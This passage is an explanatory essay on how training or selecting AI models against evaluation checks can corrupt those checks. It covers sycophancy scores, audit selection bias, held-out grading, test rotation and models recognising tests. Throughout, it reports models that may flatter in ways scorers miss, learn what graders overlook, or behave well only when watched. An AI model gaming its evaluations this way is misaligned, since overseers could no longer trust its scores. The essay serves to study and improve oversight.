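A serious objection to this approach is that Goodhart's law applies to the checks too. For example, OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The average sycophancy score on fixed prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. A fall in a score used for training could mean that the model flatters less, or that it flatters in ways the scorer no longer detects.

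Companies can also create this problem by using a check to choose which version to release, even if they don't train on it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* makes this argument about A/B tests, which usually favour versions that keep people coming back. Selection can also inflate the results of random audits. Suppose an operator audits 400 answers from each of ten versions, all with a true q of 0.80, and releases the one with the best result. Each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, and the best of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the released version would appear about 3 points better than it is.

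Auditing a fresh random sample from the winner removes this error, because luck in the first sample does not carry over. But if the experts favour a confident tone, for example, they will overrate the winner again, so someone with different habits or more information has to grade at least part of the fresh sample.

Holding checks out of training helps only if the company holds out the grading method as well as the prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* keeps its evaluation conversations and prompts completely separate from the training data, but one of its evaluations measures how often the reward models used in training prefer the new version. If those reward models have a blind spot, new prompts will not reveal it, though the human comparisons that *CharacterFlywheel* also uses might.

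Rotating test items helps when models have learned the old ones or nearly all models pass them. OpenAI replaced an older set of tests for prohibited content with harder conversations because the scores had become too high to show further progress. After a rotation, though, a fall in the score may come from harder items. The operator can measure the difference in difficulty by running both sets on the same model before retiring the old one.

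Random samples of real traffic are harder for a model to recognise as a test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated deployments as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations. Random sampling also prevents the model from behaving well only on the outputs that experts will examine. But if the company trains the model on the experts' verdicts, the model may still learn what the experts overlook.

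None of these precautions removes the pressure entirely, because operators run checks in order to act on them. But an audit that decides one release a month exerts much less pressure than a reward applied to millions of outputs during training. Outsiders can also test a model with measures that its developer did not use. Digital Trends reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. These findings make it less likely that OpenAI's models had merely learned to satisfy the company's own sycophancy score.
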